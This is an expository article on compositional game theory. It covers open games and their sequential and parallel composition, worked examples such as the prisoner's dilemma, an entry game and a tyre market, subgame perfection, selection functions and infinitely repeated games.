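Game semantics, a branch of logic and computer science, describes a program's behaviour as a dialogue between a System and its Environment. In the thesis, Hedges considered the resemblance to open games a coincidence. Pavlovic later pointed out that lenses form a dialectica category, a structure from logic that already had an interpretation as a dialogue, and the 2019 paper builds on this remark. In this interpretation, an open game has four steps, shown here with the entrant's decision:

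1. The Environment chooses an observation: High.
2. The System chooses a move: In.
3. The Environment chooses a payoff: 2.
4. The System chooses the coutility: ∗, the only option.

A plan for the System's two steps is a lens, since get determines the move and put determines the coutility. A plan for the Environment's two steps is a context (x,k). The System wins if its strategy profile is an equilibrium in that context, and the Environment tries to prevent this.

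The four steps alone do not determine who has won, because that also depends on the payoff that staying out would have given. The best response relation must therefore take the whole function k as input, as a selection function does.

The entrant has no strategy that wins in every context. Whatever move the entrant plans after High, the Environment can choose High and a k that gives a payoff of 0 for that move and 1 for the other. Hedges notes that profiles which always win are rare in real examples, so it is more useful to ask which profiles win in a given context.

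The System can also win when its players could all do better. Several players may control it together, each pursuing their own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the System wins at (D,D) and loses at (C,C), although both players get more at (C,C). Hedges concedes that calling an optimal choice a win may mean nothing within game theory itself. The hostile Environment is likewise only a device for testing a profile, since real competitors have no particular wish to upset each other's equilibria.

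The roles of System and Environment depend on the point of view. Hedges borrows an example from the computer scientist Samson Abramsky, in which Tom, Tim and Tony talk in a room. Tom is the System from his own point of view and the other two are his Environment, while for Tim the Environment is Tom and Tony. In the original entry game, the incumbent's plan helps determine the entrant's k, and the entrant's move is the incumbent's x.

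## Joining games in sequence and in parallel

A modeller can join two open games in two ways. Sequential composition, written H∘G, uses the moves of G as the observations of H. Parallel composition, written G⊗H, places the games side by side so that players in one don't observe moves in the other. Strategies and forward functions are easy to combine. Best responses are harder because they depend on a context, and the modeller starts with a context only for the combined game. Ghani and colleagues solve this by computing a context for each component from the other component's strategy.

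### One game after another

Take two open games G: (X,S) → (Y,R) and H: (Y,R) → (Z,Q). The pair in the middle must match, so the players in H can observe what G produces, and H passes back values that the players in G care about. Let σ be a strategy profile for G and τ a strategy profile for H. The composite H∘G: (X,S) → (Z,Q) has these components:

- Σ = Σ_G × Σ_H, so a profile is a pair (σ,τ)
- P((σ,τ), x) = P_H(τ, P_G(σ,x))
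- C((σ,τ), x, q) = C_G(σ, x, C_H(τ, P_G(σ,x), q))
- ((σ,τ),(σ′,τ′)) ∈ B(x,k) exactly when (σ,σ′) ∈ B_G(x,k′) and (τ,τ′) ∈ B_H(P_G(σ,x), k)

Here k′ is a new payoff function for G:

k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ,y)))

The play and coplay functions follow the formula for composing lenses. The last condition contains the two new contexts. For H, the payoff function is still k, but the state becomes P_G(σ,x), the move that G produces under σ. For G, the state is still x, but the payoff function becomes k′, where k′(y) is the value that H passes back if G produces y. To calculate it, we run H forwards from y using τ, apply k to the result to get a payoff, and convert that payoff into the returned value with H's coplay function.

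Suppose a writer chooses between a Long and a Short book. A publisher sees the manuscript, sets a High or Low price, pays the writer 30 per cent of the revenue and keeps the rest. The market determines the revenue:

| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | 100 | 60 |
| **Short** | 40 | 80 |

The writer is G and the publisher is H. The publisher's strategy τ assigns a price to each length, and the coplay function is 0.3r, where r is the revenue. If τ is "High for Long, Low for Short", then k′(Long) = 30 and k′(Short) = 24, so the writer's best response is Long. If τ is "always Low", then k′(Long) = 18 and k′(Short) = 24, so the writer's best response is Short. The writer's open game is the same in both cases.

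Both new contexts use the old strategies σ and τ, so each side responds to the other's current strategy, and the fixed points are Nash equilibria. Because τ sets a price for each length, the price can change when the writer considers a different length, even though τ stays the same. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, the writer chooses Long and the publisher plans to charge High for a Long book. These two differ only in the price planned for a Short book. In the third, the writer chooses Short because the publisher plans to charge Low for either length. That plan would cost the publisher money if a Long manuscript arrived, so it is another empty threat, which subgame perfection would exclude.

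The function k′ is the main advance over selection functions alone. According to *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025), earlier work had composed selection functions in sequence, but the modeller had to supply the first game's utility from outside. With k′, the later game determines that utility. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues give this as the reason for having coutility in *Compositional Economic Game Theory*, the slides for a 2019 talk.

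### Two games side by side

For parallel composition, the types do not have to match. Given G: (X₁,S₁) → (Y₁,R₁) and H: (X₂,S₂) → (Y₂,R₂), the composite G⊗H has type (X₁×X₂, S₁×S₂) → (Y₁×Y₂, R₁×R₂). Its components are:

- Σ = Σ_G × Σ_H
- P((σ,τ), (x₁,x₂)) = (P_G(σ,x₁), P_H(τ,x₂))
- C((σ,τ), (x₁,x₂), (r₁,r₂)) = (C_G(σ,x₁,r₁), C_H(τ,x₂,r₂))
- ((σ,τ),(σ′,τ′)) ∈ B((x₁,x₂),k) exactly when (σ,σ′) ∈ B_G(x₁,k₁) and (τ,τ′) ∈ B_H(x₂,k₂)

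The two new payoff functions are:

k₁(y₁) = the first entry of k(y₁, P_H(τ,x₂))

k₂(y₂) = the second entry of k(P_G(σ,x₁), y₂)

No wire runs between G and H, but the players can still affect each other because k assigns payoffs to pairs of moves. In k₁, H's move stays at P_H(τ,x₂) for every y₁, whereas in sequential composition the later players' moves can change with y. If G and H are single decisions without observations, the rule reduces to the Nash product.

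### The prisoner's dilemma from its parts

A modeller can build the prisoner's dilemma from two decisions, a payoff function and a counit. Neither player observes anything, so each decision has type (1,1) → ({C,D}, ℝ). Side by side, they form

D₁⊗D₂: (1,1) → ({C,D}×{C,D}, ℝ×ℝ)

The payoff function q comes next. It sends each pair of moves to the payoffs in the original table, for example (C,D) to (0,3). It acts only on the forward wires, and the backward wires for the two payoffs run past it, so this stage has type ({C,D}×{C,D}, ℝ×ℝ) → (ℝ×ℝ, ℝ×ℝ). Finally, a counit of type (ℝ×ℝ, ℝ×ℝ) → (1,1) sends the payoffs back. The result has type (1,1) → (1,1). Hedges calls an open game of this type closed because it has no loose wires.

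To find the best responses, start with the sequential rule. As in the entrant's decision, the payoff function followed by a counit gives the players q itself as their k′. The parallel rule then splits q into one function for each player:

| Current profile | k₁(C), k₁(D) | k₂(C), k₂(D) | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | (D,D) |
| (C,D) | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | (D,D) |
| (D,C) | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | (D,D) |
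| (D,D) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (D,D) |

D always has the larger value, so all four profiles link only to (D,D), as in the classical game. The modeller can build any other game with two players and two moves each by replacing only q.

### A second player who sees the first move

Composing two decisions in sequence is not enough to let the second player see the first player's move, because the decisions' types do not match. The first decision must receive a number back as its payoff, but the second passes back only ∗. Sequential composition also hides the first player's move from every component after the second decision, yet the payoffs usually depend on both moves.

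Ghani and colleagues therefore define a decision that also passes on what its player has seen. A function copies the observation x, sending one copy to the player and the other directly to the output. The resulting open game has type (X,1) → (X×Y, ℝ). Its play function returns (x,σ(x)), and σ′ is a best response in the context (x,k) if σ′(x) maximises k(x,y) over all y. The entrant with the demand report needed a separate payoff function for each report, but here a single function k(x,y) gives the payoffs for both.

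Placing this open game after the first decision, with the first player's payoff wire running past it, gives a two-stage game. A profile consists of a move σ₁ and a function σ₂ from first moves to second moves. With a payoff function q and a counit at the end, (σ₁′,σ₂′) is a best response to (σ₁,σ₂) under two conditions:

- σ₁′ maximises q₁(x, σ₂(x)) over all x
- σ₂′(σ₁) maximises q₂(σ₁, y) over all y

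For more stages, the modeller repeats the step and gives each new player a copy of all earlier moves.

The entry game almost fits this pattern. In the original tree, the incumbent has nothing to do after Out, but the basic construction gives every player the same options whatever happened before. The incumbent must therefore choose Accommodate or Fight even after Out, where the choice has no effect. It now has four strategies instead of two, so the game has eight profiles, four of which are equilibria. In two of these, the entrant goes In and the incumbent would accommodate entry. In the other two, the entrant stays Out and the incumbent would fight entry. Within each pair, the profiles differ only in the incumbent's choice after Out. Ghani and colleagues note that removing such restrictions usually takes additional operators.

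The modeller can also limit what the second player sees by placing a function between the copy and that player. If the function deletes the move, the game becomes simultaneous. If it maps several prices to the label "expensive", the second player learns the price range but not the exact price. Hedges gives poker as an example of a game in which players see only part of what has happened.

Games can be composed only through wires that the modeller has left open. The finished entry game has none, so the modeller cannot attach a regulator to it, even in this theory. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (2016) therefore starts from open building blocks and closes the game last, using operations that do not exist for closed games alone. A modeller who knows that a policy may come first must give the firms' decisions an input for it. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open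 Games* (2017) offers another method, an operator that takes an existing game and lets its players choose a separate profile for every earlier move. Composition makes the game easier to assemble but does not reduce its number of profiles. The original entry game has four profiles, so three policies give 4³ = 64 combinations of profiles, and multiplying by the regulator's three choices gives the same 192 cells as the classical normal form.

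### String diagrams and the tyre market

In a string diagram, time runs from left to right. A decision is a box. An observation wire enters the box on the left, a move wire leaves on the right, and a payoff wire points backwards into the right side. A player who observes nothing appears as a triangle. A dot where one wire splits into two represents copying, and a wire that turns back towards the left is a counit.

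The diagram of the prisoner's dilemma has two triangles on the left, one above the other. Their move wires run into a box for q, and two payoff wires leave the box and bend back to the triangles. Replacing the box with two crossing wires gives the diagram for the games built from fix and anti-fix.

Researchers used these diagrams only informally until Hedges proved a coherence theorem that makes them exact. A modeller can stretch wires, move boxes and slide a function round a bend without changing the open game that the diagram represents, provided that no wire bends from backwards to forwards. Two diagrams can also represent the same open game when neither can be deformed into the other. For example, raising the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 30 leaves every pure best response unchanged, but moving wires cannot turn one payoff box into the other.

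The tyre market described earlier joins games both in sequence and in parallel. Its diagram starts with a triangle for the supplier. The price wire splits into three copies, one for each carmaker and one for the payoff function. The carmakers' boxes sit one above the other. Three payoff wires bend back, one to each player.

A numerical example shows how the contexts differ. The tyres for one car cost 1 or 4, each firm makes one or two cars, and each car sells for 7 minus the total number of cars. There are no other costs, so the supplier earns the tyre price times the number of cars. The supplier has two strategies and each firm has four, which makes 2×4×4 = 32 profiles. In one profile, the supplier charges 4, and each firm plans to make two cars if the price is 1 and one car if it is 4.

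The supplier's payoff function depends on both carmakers' plans. A price of 1 would lead to four cars and a payoff of 4, while a price of 4 leads to two cars and a payoff of 8, so the supplier keeps the price at 4. Each carmaker observes this price, and its payoff function holds the rival's output fixed at one car. Making one car earns 7 − 2 − 4 = 1, while making two earns 2×(7 − 3 − 4) = 0. No player gains by switching, so the profile is an equilibrium. Each carmaker's output responds to changes in the tyre price but not to changes in the other carmaker's output.

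To draw this market as a game tree, an economist has to put one carmaker before the other and then mark the positions that the second cannot tell apart. Ghani and colleagues consider the open game a more appropriate picture. It shows more directly who sees what, though the predictions are the same.

### Agreement with the classical theory

The theorems of Ghani and colleagues mentioned earlier cover simultaneous games and games in which every player sees all earlier moves. The theorem for simultaneous games holds for every payoff function q. The one for sequential games assumes that a different player moves at each stage and that earlier moves do not change the available options. Both theorems show that the open game has the same best response relation as the classical game, including for profiles that are not equilibria. The results extend to goals other than maximizing payoffs if selection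 functions replace argmax.

Hedges's 2018 slides state a broader result, called the "fundamental theorem of compositional game theory", without proof. It matches game trees of finite depth with closed games built in finitely many steps from maximising decisions and components without players, using only ∘ and ⊗. The trees include those in which players see only part of what has happened. The match covers strategy profiles and pure Nash equilibria.

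Ghani and colleagues also show that open games form a symmetric monoidal category. Its objects are pairs of sets such as (X,S), its morphisms are open games, and its unit is (1,1). Three games in a row can be grouped either way because the middle game always gets its state from the first game and its payoff function from the last. In the thesis, Hedges checks the law for two rows of two games by comparing the states and payoff functions that each component receives.

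### What composes and what does not

Best responses and equilibria both compose if the modeller knows them for every context. In the version of the theory by Atkey and colleagues, which records only equilibria, (σ,τ) is an equilibrium of H∘G exactly when σ is an equilibrium of G and τ is an equilibrium of H, each in its adjusted context.

Knowing the equilibria of each component in a single context is not enough. Suppose a stubborn player who always defects replaces the payoff-maximising first player in the prisoner's dilemma. The best responses stay the same, because the maximiser also defects against either move. But if the payoffs of (C,D) and (D,C) are exchanged, the maximiser cooperates and the stubborn player still defects. The two players agree in every context that arises in the original game, but their best response relations over all contexts differ.

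A game can also lose desirable properties when it becomes part of a larger game. *A Compositional Game to Fairly Divide Homogeneous Cake* (Jansma, 2023) gives an example based on the rule "I cut, you choose". With two players and a uniform cake, the cutter does best by cutting it in half, so both get equal shares. Jansma then chains copies of the game, so that each chooser cuts their piece for the next player. Every cutter still halves the piece, so four players end up with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With six players, the division is about as unequal as income in the most unequal countries.

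The division is fair again if the player with the larger piece must always cut next. With three players, the first cut then produces pieces of 1/3 and 2/3. Whoever holds the larger piece halves it with the third player, and everyone gets a third. Jansma proves that equal shares are an equilibrium for any number n of players, with only n−1 cuts. Both versions use the same two-player rule and differ only in how the rounds are connected, so the two-player result alone is not enough to determine whether the larger game is fair.

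A composite game may also lack an equilibrium even when each of its components has one. In matching pennies, each player has two options, so argmax always selects at least one, and each decision has an equilibrium in every context. But the composite has no pure equilibrium, because at every pair of choices, one player wants to switch. Best responses lead from (A,A) to (A,B), then to (B,B), then to (B,A) and back to (A,A).

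A parallel composite can therefore lack a pure equilibrium even when its components have one. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for the finished game if players may randomise. In this case, letting the second player see the first move also produces two pure equilibria, one for each first move. In both, the second player plans to choose the opposite of the first player's choice.

### Is the composition only bookkeeping?

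A sceptic could object that the composition rules do very little and that all of the game theory is in the context. Each component already comes with its best responses in every possible context, so the rules only have to look up the right ones.

Ghani and colleagues answer that a context is much simpler than the environment it stands for. A definition that had to refer to every open game that might surround a component would be hardly tractable, so "the future is abstracted into a single utility function". The publisher might deal with printers, bookshops and rival authors, but the writer's payoff function would still consist of two numbers, one for Long and one for Short.

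The reply is convincing about the connection between components, but composition does not make games easier to solve. To calculate the writer's two numbers, the modeller needs a strategy for everyone who acts later, and whether those strategies are best responses depends on what the writer does. The modeller can use the composition rules to check a proposed strategy profile, but not to find one. In the earlier game with twenty players, checking one profile takes twenty comparisons, but there are more than a million profiles to check.

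Composition guarantees that if two components have the same strategies, play function, coplay function and best responses, a modeller can replace one with the other in any larger game without changing that game's best responses. A single payoff table offers no such guarantee because it has no components to replace.

Other methods for combining games are less precise. *Game Petri Nets* (2026), which proposes its own way to model large strategic systems, calls the composition of open games "algebraic and exact". It compares this with meta-games, in which each strategy is a policy for playing some underlying game. In one common form of meta-game, a learning algorithm produces the policies and the modeller estimates the payoffs. The paper treats the two methods as complementary, because a meta-game can help to solve a game while an open game describes how information flows inside it.

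### When two games count as the same

Joining open games in sequence does not strictly satisfy the associativity law of a category. Suppose G, H and I have the profiles σ, τ and υ. Joining G and H first gives the profile ((σ,τ),υ), while joining H and I first gives (σ,(τ,υ)). These contain the same information but are different objects, so the two composites are not strictly equal.

Ghani and colleagues solve this by treating equivalent open games as the same. Two open games of the same type are equivalent if a one-to-one matching between their strategy profiles preserves the play function, the coplay function and the best response relation. Moving the brackets in a strategy profile gives such a matching. Equivalent games remain equivalent after composition, so the category can use classes of equivalent games as its morphisms.

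Oddly, this makes the prisoner's dilemma equal to a one-player game with four options. In the one-player game, the player chooses a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number as a payoff, so the only best response from any current choice is 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only best response from any profile is (D,D). We can match (D,D) with 4 and the other three profiles with 1, 2 and 3 in any order. Both games are closed, so their play and coplay functions are trivial, and the matching preserves everything the definition requires.

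The equality holds only once the games are closed. Before the modeller adds the payoffs, the two-player game has two payoff wires and the one-player game has one, so their types differ and they cannot be equivalent. After the games are closed, the best response relation no longer shows how many players there are, or that both prisoners would get more at (C,C). An analyst who wants to know whether a group could do better therefore needs to keep the components and the payoff function.

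In practice, people can ignore the brackets. The other option is to use a richer structure, such as a bicategory, which also has maps between open games. The two games then remain distinct, and the matching is a reversible map between them. *Morphisms of open games* (2017) develops a related structure called a double category. Hedges later called the choice between bicategory and quotient "an uninteresting technicality", which is fair when calculating equilibria, since the matching preserves them.

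## Threats off the path of play, subgame perfection and repeated games

The sequential composition rule of Ghani and colleagues allows an equilibrium of the entry game that relies on an empty threat, although subgame perfection would exclude it. Finding a fix was harder than Hedges expected.

### The entry game under the ordinary rule

As an open game, the entry game has eight pure profiles, because the incumbent must also plan a move after Out:

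| Entrant's move | Incumbent's plan after In | Incumbent's plan after Out | Entrant's payoff from In, Out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Accommodate | Accommodate | 1, 0 | equilibrium |
| In | Accommodate | Fight | 1, 0 | equilibrium |
| In | Fight | Accommodate | -1, 0 | both would switch |
| In | Fight | Fight | -1, 0 | both would switch |
| Out | Accommodate | Accommodate | 1, 0 | entrant would switch |
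| Out | Accommodate | Fight | 1, 0 | entrant would switch |
| Out | Fight | Accommodate | -1, 0 | equilibrium |
| Out | Fight | Fight | -1, 0 | equilibrium |

The last two equilibria depend on the empty threat. They survive because the composition rule, which we call the ordinary rule, tests the later game H only at P_G(σ,x), the state that the earlier game G produces. If the entrant stays out, this state is Out, where every plan is a best response for the incumbent, including a plan to fight after entry. The entrant uses that plan to calculate that going In is worth -1, so the plan determines the entrant's choice even though the rule never checks whether the incumbent would follow it.

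In standard game theory, one first describes a game and then chooses an equilibrium concept. *Morphisms of open games* points out that an open game already has Nash equilibrium built in, because both composition rules let each component respond to fixed strategies in the other.

### Does the order of play still matter?

In *subgame perfect equilibrium for open games*, a discussion on a forum for category theorists, Piedeleu (2021) asked what sequential composition is for if it does not give subgame perfection. The second player's decision takes the first player's move as an input, but Piedeleu suspected that this input makes no difference, because the first player seems to act as if nobody will observe the move. The equilibria should then be the same as if both players moved at once.

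Hedges replied in the same discussion that the input lets the second player's strategy depend on the first move, which is impossible when the moves are simultaneous. Piedeleu accepted this but maintained that the dependence does not affect the equilibria.

The entry game seems to support Piedeleu. If the incumbent has to choose without seeing the entrant's move, the equilibria are (In, Accommodate) and (Out, Fight), which lead to the same outcomes as before.

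Matching pennies shows that the claim is false in general, because it has no pure equilibrium unless the second player can see the first coin. If the first player is the one who wants the coins to match, the second player's four plans lead to these results:

| Second player's plan | If the first player chooses A | If the first player chooses B | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | match | differ | none |
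| Always B | differ | match | none |
| Copy the first coin | match | match | none |
| Choose the opposite | differ | differ | two, one for each first move |

Under each of the first three plans, the first player can get a match, and the second player would then want to change the plan. Under the last plan, the second player wins whatever the first player does, so neither player gains by switching. The order of play therefore matters even under the ordinary rule, because the first player's payoff function is calculated from the second player's whole plan, so the expected reply changes with the first move.

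Piedeleu's claim would be correct for a different simultaneous game, in which the players choose whole plans instead of single moves. This game is the normal form of the sequential game, and the two have the same Nash equilibria by definition. The order of play determines which plans are available, but the Nash condition does not require a plan to make sense after moves that nobody makes.

### Testing the later game after every deviation

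Hedges had already included a stricter composition rule in the 2016 thesis, and *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* adopted it in 2017. The condition on the earlier game G stays the same. The condition on the later game H becomes:

(τ,τ′) ∈ B_H(P_G(σ″,x), k) for every σ″ ∈ Σ_G

H must now play a best response at every state that some profile of G could produce. In the entry game, the incumbent's plan must be a best response after In as well as after Out. Only Accommodate is a best response after In, so the two profiles with the empty threat are no longer equilibria. The two remaining equilibria differ only in the incumbent's choice after Out, which doesn't affect payoffs.

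Hedges rejects testing H at every element of Y, whether or not G can produce it. A copying function may come before a decision, and the player then only ever sees pairs of the form (x,x). In the tyre market, for example, both carmakers receive a copy of the same price. Testing every pair of prices would include the case where one carmaker has seen a price of 1 and the other a price of 4, which the supplier cannot bring about.

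In the numerical version of that market, which has 32 profiles, the ordinary rule accepts four equilibria. In all of them, the supplier charges 4 and each carmaker responds by making one car. The carmakers' plans for a price of 1 can be anything, because even four cars at that price would earn the supplier only 4 instead of 8. But if the price were 1, each carmaker would do better by making two cars, earning 6 instead of 4 if the rival made one car and 4 instead of 3 if the rival made two. The stricter rule therefore leaves only the equilibrium in which both carmakers plan to make two cars at a price of 1.

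Hedges proves that the stricter rule gives exactly the classical subgame perfect equilibria in pure strategies for sequential games where every player sees all earlier moves. The stricter rule is harder to compute with because a program has to go through every strategy of the earlier game, and there may be infinitely many. Hedges's prototype software always used the ordinary rule, even when drafts of the thesis used only the stricter one.

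### Two readings of one diagram

The stricter rule has a more serious defect, which concerns the interchange law, the monoidal law for two rows of two boxes:

(H₁∘G₁)⊗(H₂∘G₂) = (H₁⊗H₂)∘(G₁⊗G₂)

Hedges originally claimed that open games formed a symmetric monoidal category under the stricter rule, but the thesis examiners noticed that a required check was missing, and the claim turned out to be false.

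A coordination game shows the failure. Two players choose A or B simultaneously, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. Let H₁ be the first player's decision, G₂ the second player's, and G₁ and H₂ identities, which are just wires. The diagram then contains two unconnected boxes, with the second player's box further to the left.

If we join the rows first, each row is a single decision, because adding an identity changes nothing. Placing the two decisions side by side then gives the usual equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B).

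If we join the columns first, the left column G₁⊗G₂ contains the second player's decision and the right column H₁⊗H₂ contains the first player's. The stricter rule tests the right column at every state that the left column can produce:

| Second player's move | First player's payoff from A | First player's payoff from B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | A |
| B | 0 | 1 | B |

The first player does not observe the second player's move, so the first player's strategy is a single move, which would have to be best in both rows. Neither A nor B is best in both, so this reading has no equilibria. Under the ordinary rule, only the row for the second player's actual move counts, and both readings give two equilibria.

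Under the stricter rule, the condition that a simultaneous player's move must meet depends on where the player's box is drawn. A player drawn further to the right needs a move that is best against every move the player on the left might make. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is best against either move.

Hedges explains the failure by saying that, when the columns are joined first, G₁ and G₂ reason about each other as though they might deviate. But the formulas in the thesis hold the profiles of G₁ and G₂ fixed when testing those two games against each other. The problem is instead that they test H₁ against every profile of G₂ and H₂ against every profile of G₁. Hedges still considers the reading by rows more likely to be correct, as the coordination game suggests, and calls the stricter rule wrong. *Morphisms of open games* later describes it as a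 "failed attempt".

*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* nevertheless states as a theorem that open games form a symmetric monoidal category under this rule. The coordination game is a counterexample. The paper's account of repeated games does not depend on the interchange law, because it joins the rounds only in sequence.

Hedges proposed giving every open game a fifth component, a collection of its subgames, built up as the games are joined. The best response relation would take a subgame as an additional input, and a subgame perfect equilibrium would have to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. This idea predates the stricter rule, which Hedges introduced as a simpler way to get the same result.

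### Conditioning a game on earlier moves

*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* also contains a tool that works without the stricter rule. This is the conditioning operator, which turns a game H: (X,S) → (Y,R) into a game A → H that responds separately to every element of a set A. The new game has type (A×X, S) → (A×Y, R) and these components:

- a strategy profile is a function f: A → Σ_H
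- the play function sends (a,x) to (a, P_H(f(a),x))
- the coplay function returns C_H(f(a),x,r)
- f is an equilibrium in the context ((a,x),k) if, for every a′ in A, f(a′) is an equilibrium of H in the context (x, k(a′,−))

The last condition does not depend on a, the element that actually occurred. In the entry game, A is {In, Out} and H is the incumbent's decision. Even if the entrant stays out, f(In) must be optimal after entry, so it must be Accommodate. The ordinary rule can therefore join the entrant's decision to A → H without allowing the empty threat again, and the interchange law still holds.

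H can also contain several players. In the tyre market, A is the set of prices {1,4} and H consists of the two carmakers' decisions side by side. A profile f is an equilibrium if f(1) is an equilibrium between the carmakers when the price is 1 and f(4) is one when the price is 4. This matches the textbook definition, in which each subgame starts after a price that both carmakers know.

However, the modeller has to choose A, which determines where the subgames begin. If A contains results that the earlier game can never produce, the players need sensible plans for those too, which is the requirement Hedges wanted to avoid. Conditioning also lets every player in H observe a, so it does not suit a game in which only some of the later players observe the earlier move.

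### Equilibria that split into stages

*Morphisms of open games* distinguishes between kinds of equilibrium without changing the open games or their composition. It uses a double category, which has two kinds of arrow and squares that connect them. In this double category, the arrows are open games and lenses, and the squares are maps between open games.

A special case of these maps, called a state of an open game G, consists of a strategy profile σ and a payoff function k such that σ is an equilibrium in the context (h,k) for every possible history h. (This is not the same as the state x in a context.) For a single decision where k depends only on the move, this means that the player chooses a move that maximizes k after every observation.

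If τ is a state of H with payoff function k, and σ is a state of G with the payoff function k′ calculated from τ and k, then (σ,τ) is a state of the sequential composite H∘G. The paper calls this result backward induction.

A composite can also have states that do not arise in this way. In the entry game, the finished composite has only one possible history, since nothing comes before the entrant's move. Its states are therefore its Nash equilibria, including those with the empty threat. In one of these, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. The incumbent's part of this profile is not a state of the incumbent's stage, because fighting is not optimal after the history In. If the entrant goes in and the incumbent plans to accommodate, both parts are states of their own stages.

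Hedges proves that this works generally for finite sequential games in which every player sees all earlier moves and the options at each stage are fixed. The states of the composite are the pure Nash equilibria, and those that split into one state for each stage are the subgame perfect equilibria. A modeller can build the game once and then look for either kind of equilibrium, as in ordinary game theory. Hedges concedes that this approach takes far more mathematical machinery than the conditioning operator.

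Splitting means something different for games placed side by side. Joining two states in parallel gives the payoff function k(y₁,y₂) = (k₁(y₁), k₂(y₂)), so neither player's payoff depends on the other's move. An equilibrium in which simultaneous players affect each other's payoffs therefore never splits into a state for each player.

The same paper removes the incumbent's irrelevant choice after Out with an operator called external choice, which combines several games and uses the history to determine which is played. A strategy profile for the combination contains one profile for each game. After Out, the entry game continues with a component that has no players, and after In it continues with the incumbent's decision. The first continuation has one profile and the second has two, so with the entrant's two moves the whole game has four profiles, as in the original tree. A state of an external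 choice consists of a state for each branch, so (In, Accommodate) is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

*Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory* (Bolt, 2019) still listed subgame perfection among the topics for further work on open games. Two years later, Hedges told Piedeleu that the problem was "more or less solved", but that it was "kind of embarrassing how difficult this turns out to be".

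### Backward induction as a product

The repairs above check a strategy profile that someone has already proposed. Escardó and Oliva's product of selection functions calculates a solution. Suppose the first player has options X and a selection function ε that returns a single option, the second player has options Y and a selection function δ of the same kind, and q(x,y) is the outcome. The product first finds the second player's reply to every move and then uses these replies to find the first player's move:

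f(x) = δ(q(x,−))

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, f(x)))

The result is the play (a, f(a)). In the entry game, the incumbent's reply to In is Accommodate. The entrant therefore compares a payoff of 1 from In with 0 from Out, and the product returns (In, Accommodate).

For players who maximise their own payoffs, the product always returns the play of some subgame perfect equilibrium. According to Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, this remains true for infinitely many rounds if the outcome function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that moves far enough in the future make little difference to the outcome. They add that textbooks often state the opposite, on the grounds that backward induction has nowhere to start in a game without a last round.

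A selection function that returns one option must break ties, so the product may find only one of several subgame perfect plays. The natural remedy is to let selection functions return sets, as argmax does. But the first player may then face several possible replies to the same move, and needs a way to combine their outcomes into a single value.

To see why this causes trouble, change the entry game so that the incumbent gets 0 after entry whether it accommodates or fights. The entrant still gets 1 if the incumbent accommodates, -1 if it fights and 0 from staying out. Both replies are now credible. An entrant who expects accommodation goes in, and one who expects a fight stays out, so the subgame perfect plays are (In, Accommodate) and Out. Three ways of combining the replies give different answers:

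| How the entrant values In | Plays that the product returns | Compared with the subgame perfect plays |
|---|---|---|
| by the best reply, 1 | (In, Accommodate), (In, Fight) | misses Out, adds (In, Fight) |
| by the worst reply, -1 | Out | misses (In, Accommodate) |
| by the set {1,-1}, rejecting only moves that are certain to be worse | (In, Accommodate), (In, Fight), Out | adds (In, Fight) |

The product fails because it allows the entrant's expectation to differ from what the incumbent does. In the play (In, Fight), the entrant enters expecting the incumbent to accommodate, but the incumbent, being indifferent, fights. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but no single strategy profile contains both the entrant's expectation and the incumbent's reply.

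Bolt and colleagues prove that no method of combining replies avoids the problem. If the product returns exactly the subgame perfect plays for every second player and every outcome function, the first player's selection function must be constant. Such a player accepts the same options whatever they lead to, so has no preferences about the outcome. But if the second player is never indifferent between replies that matter to the first player, the product is correct for selection functions that satisfy two further conditions.

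The option in the last row of the table does correspond to a known solution concept. One move strictly dominates another if its worst possible payoff is higher than the other's best. When every player rejects only strictly dominated moves, the product returns the plays that remain after repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies in every subgame.

Open games avoid this difficulty because the best response relation starts from a complete strategy profile. The profile specifies how the incumbent breaks the tie, so the entrant's payoff from In is either 1 or -1, and the two values don't need to be combined.

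### Repeating a game for ever

A finite game has a last round, and a modeller can add earlier rounds one by one. A game that never ends has no such starting point, so *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* describes it by how it unfolds. Let G be one round and let Y be the set of its possible results. The infinitely repeated game G_ω should satisfy

G_ω ≅ (Y → G_ω)∘G

In words, the repeated game consists of one round followed by another copy of the repeated game for each result of that round.

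A coalgebra here is a game H with a map from H to (Y → H)∘G, which splits H into a first round and everything after it. A map between games sends moves to moves and profiles to profiles, and preserves play and equilibria. The final coalgebra is the one that every other coalgebra maps to in exactly one way, so it serves as a universal model of unending play. The paper proves that G_ω is this coalgebra.

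A strategy profile of G_ω assigns a profile of G to every finite list of earlier results. A play is an infinite sequence of results, and a payoff function k gives a value to each whole sequence. A profile is an equilibrium for k under two conditions:

- its first-round part is an equilibrium of G if each result y is worth k(y followed by the play that the profile leads to after y)
- for every y, the rest of the profile is an equilibrium of G_ω for the payoff function that remains after y

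This definition is circular because the second condition refers to equilibria of G_ω. Many collections of profiles could satisfy it. The smallest is empty, because a profile could enter it only if others were already there. The paper therefore takes the largest, which excludes a profile only if that profile fails the first condition after some finite list of results.

Coutility causes another difficulty, because the value that G_ω passes back would have to equal the value that one round passes back when it receives the coutility of the remaining rounds, and this equation may have many solutions or none. The paper considers only rounds that pass payoffs back unchanged, so any discounting of the future must be part of k. *Morphisms of open games* uses a different kind of map between games. It concedes that these maps are less suitable for infinite repetition, but they provide an account of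 subgame perfection and external choice that the 2017 maps do not. Hedges concludes that there may be no single best definition of a map between games.

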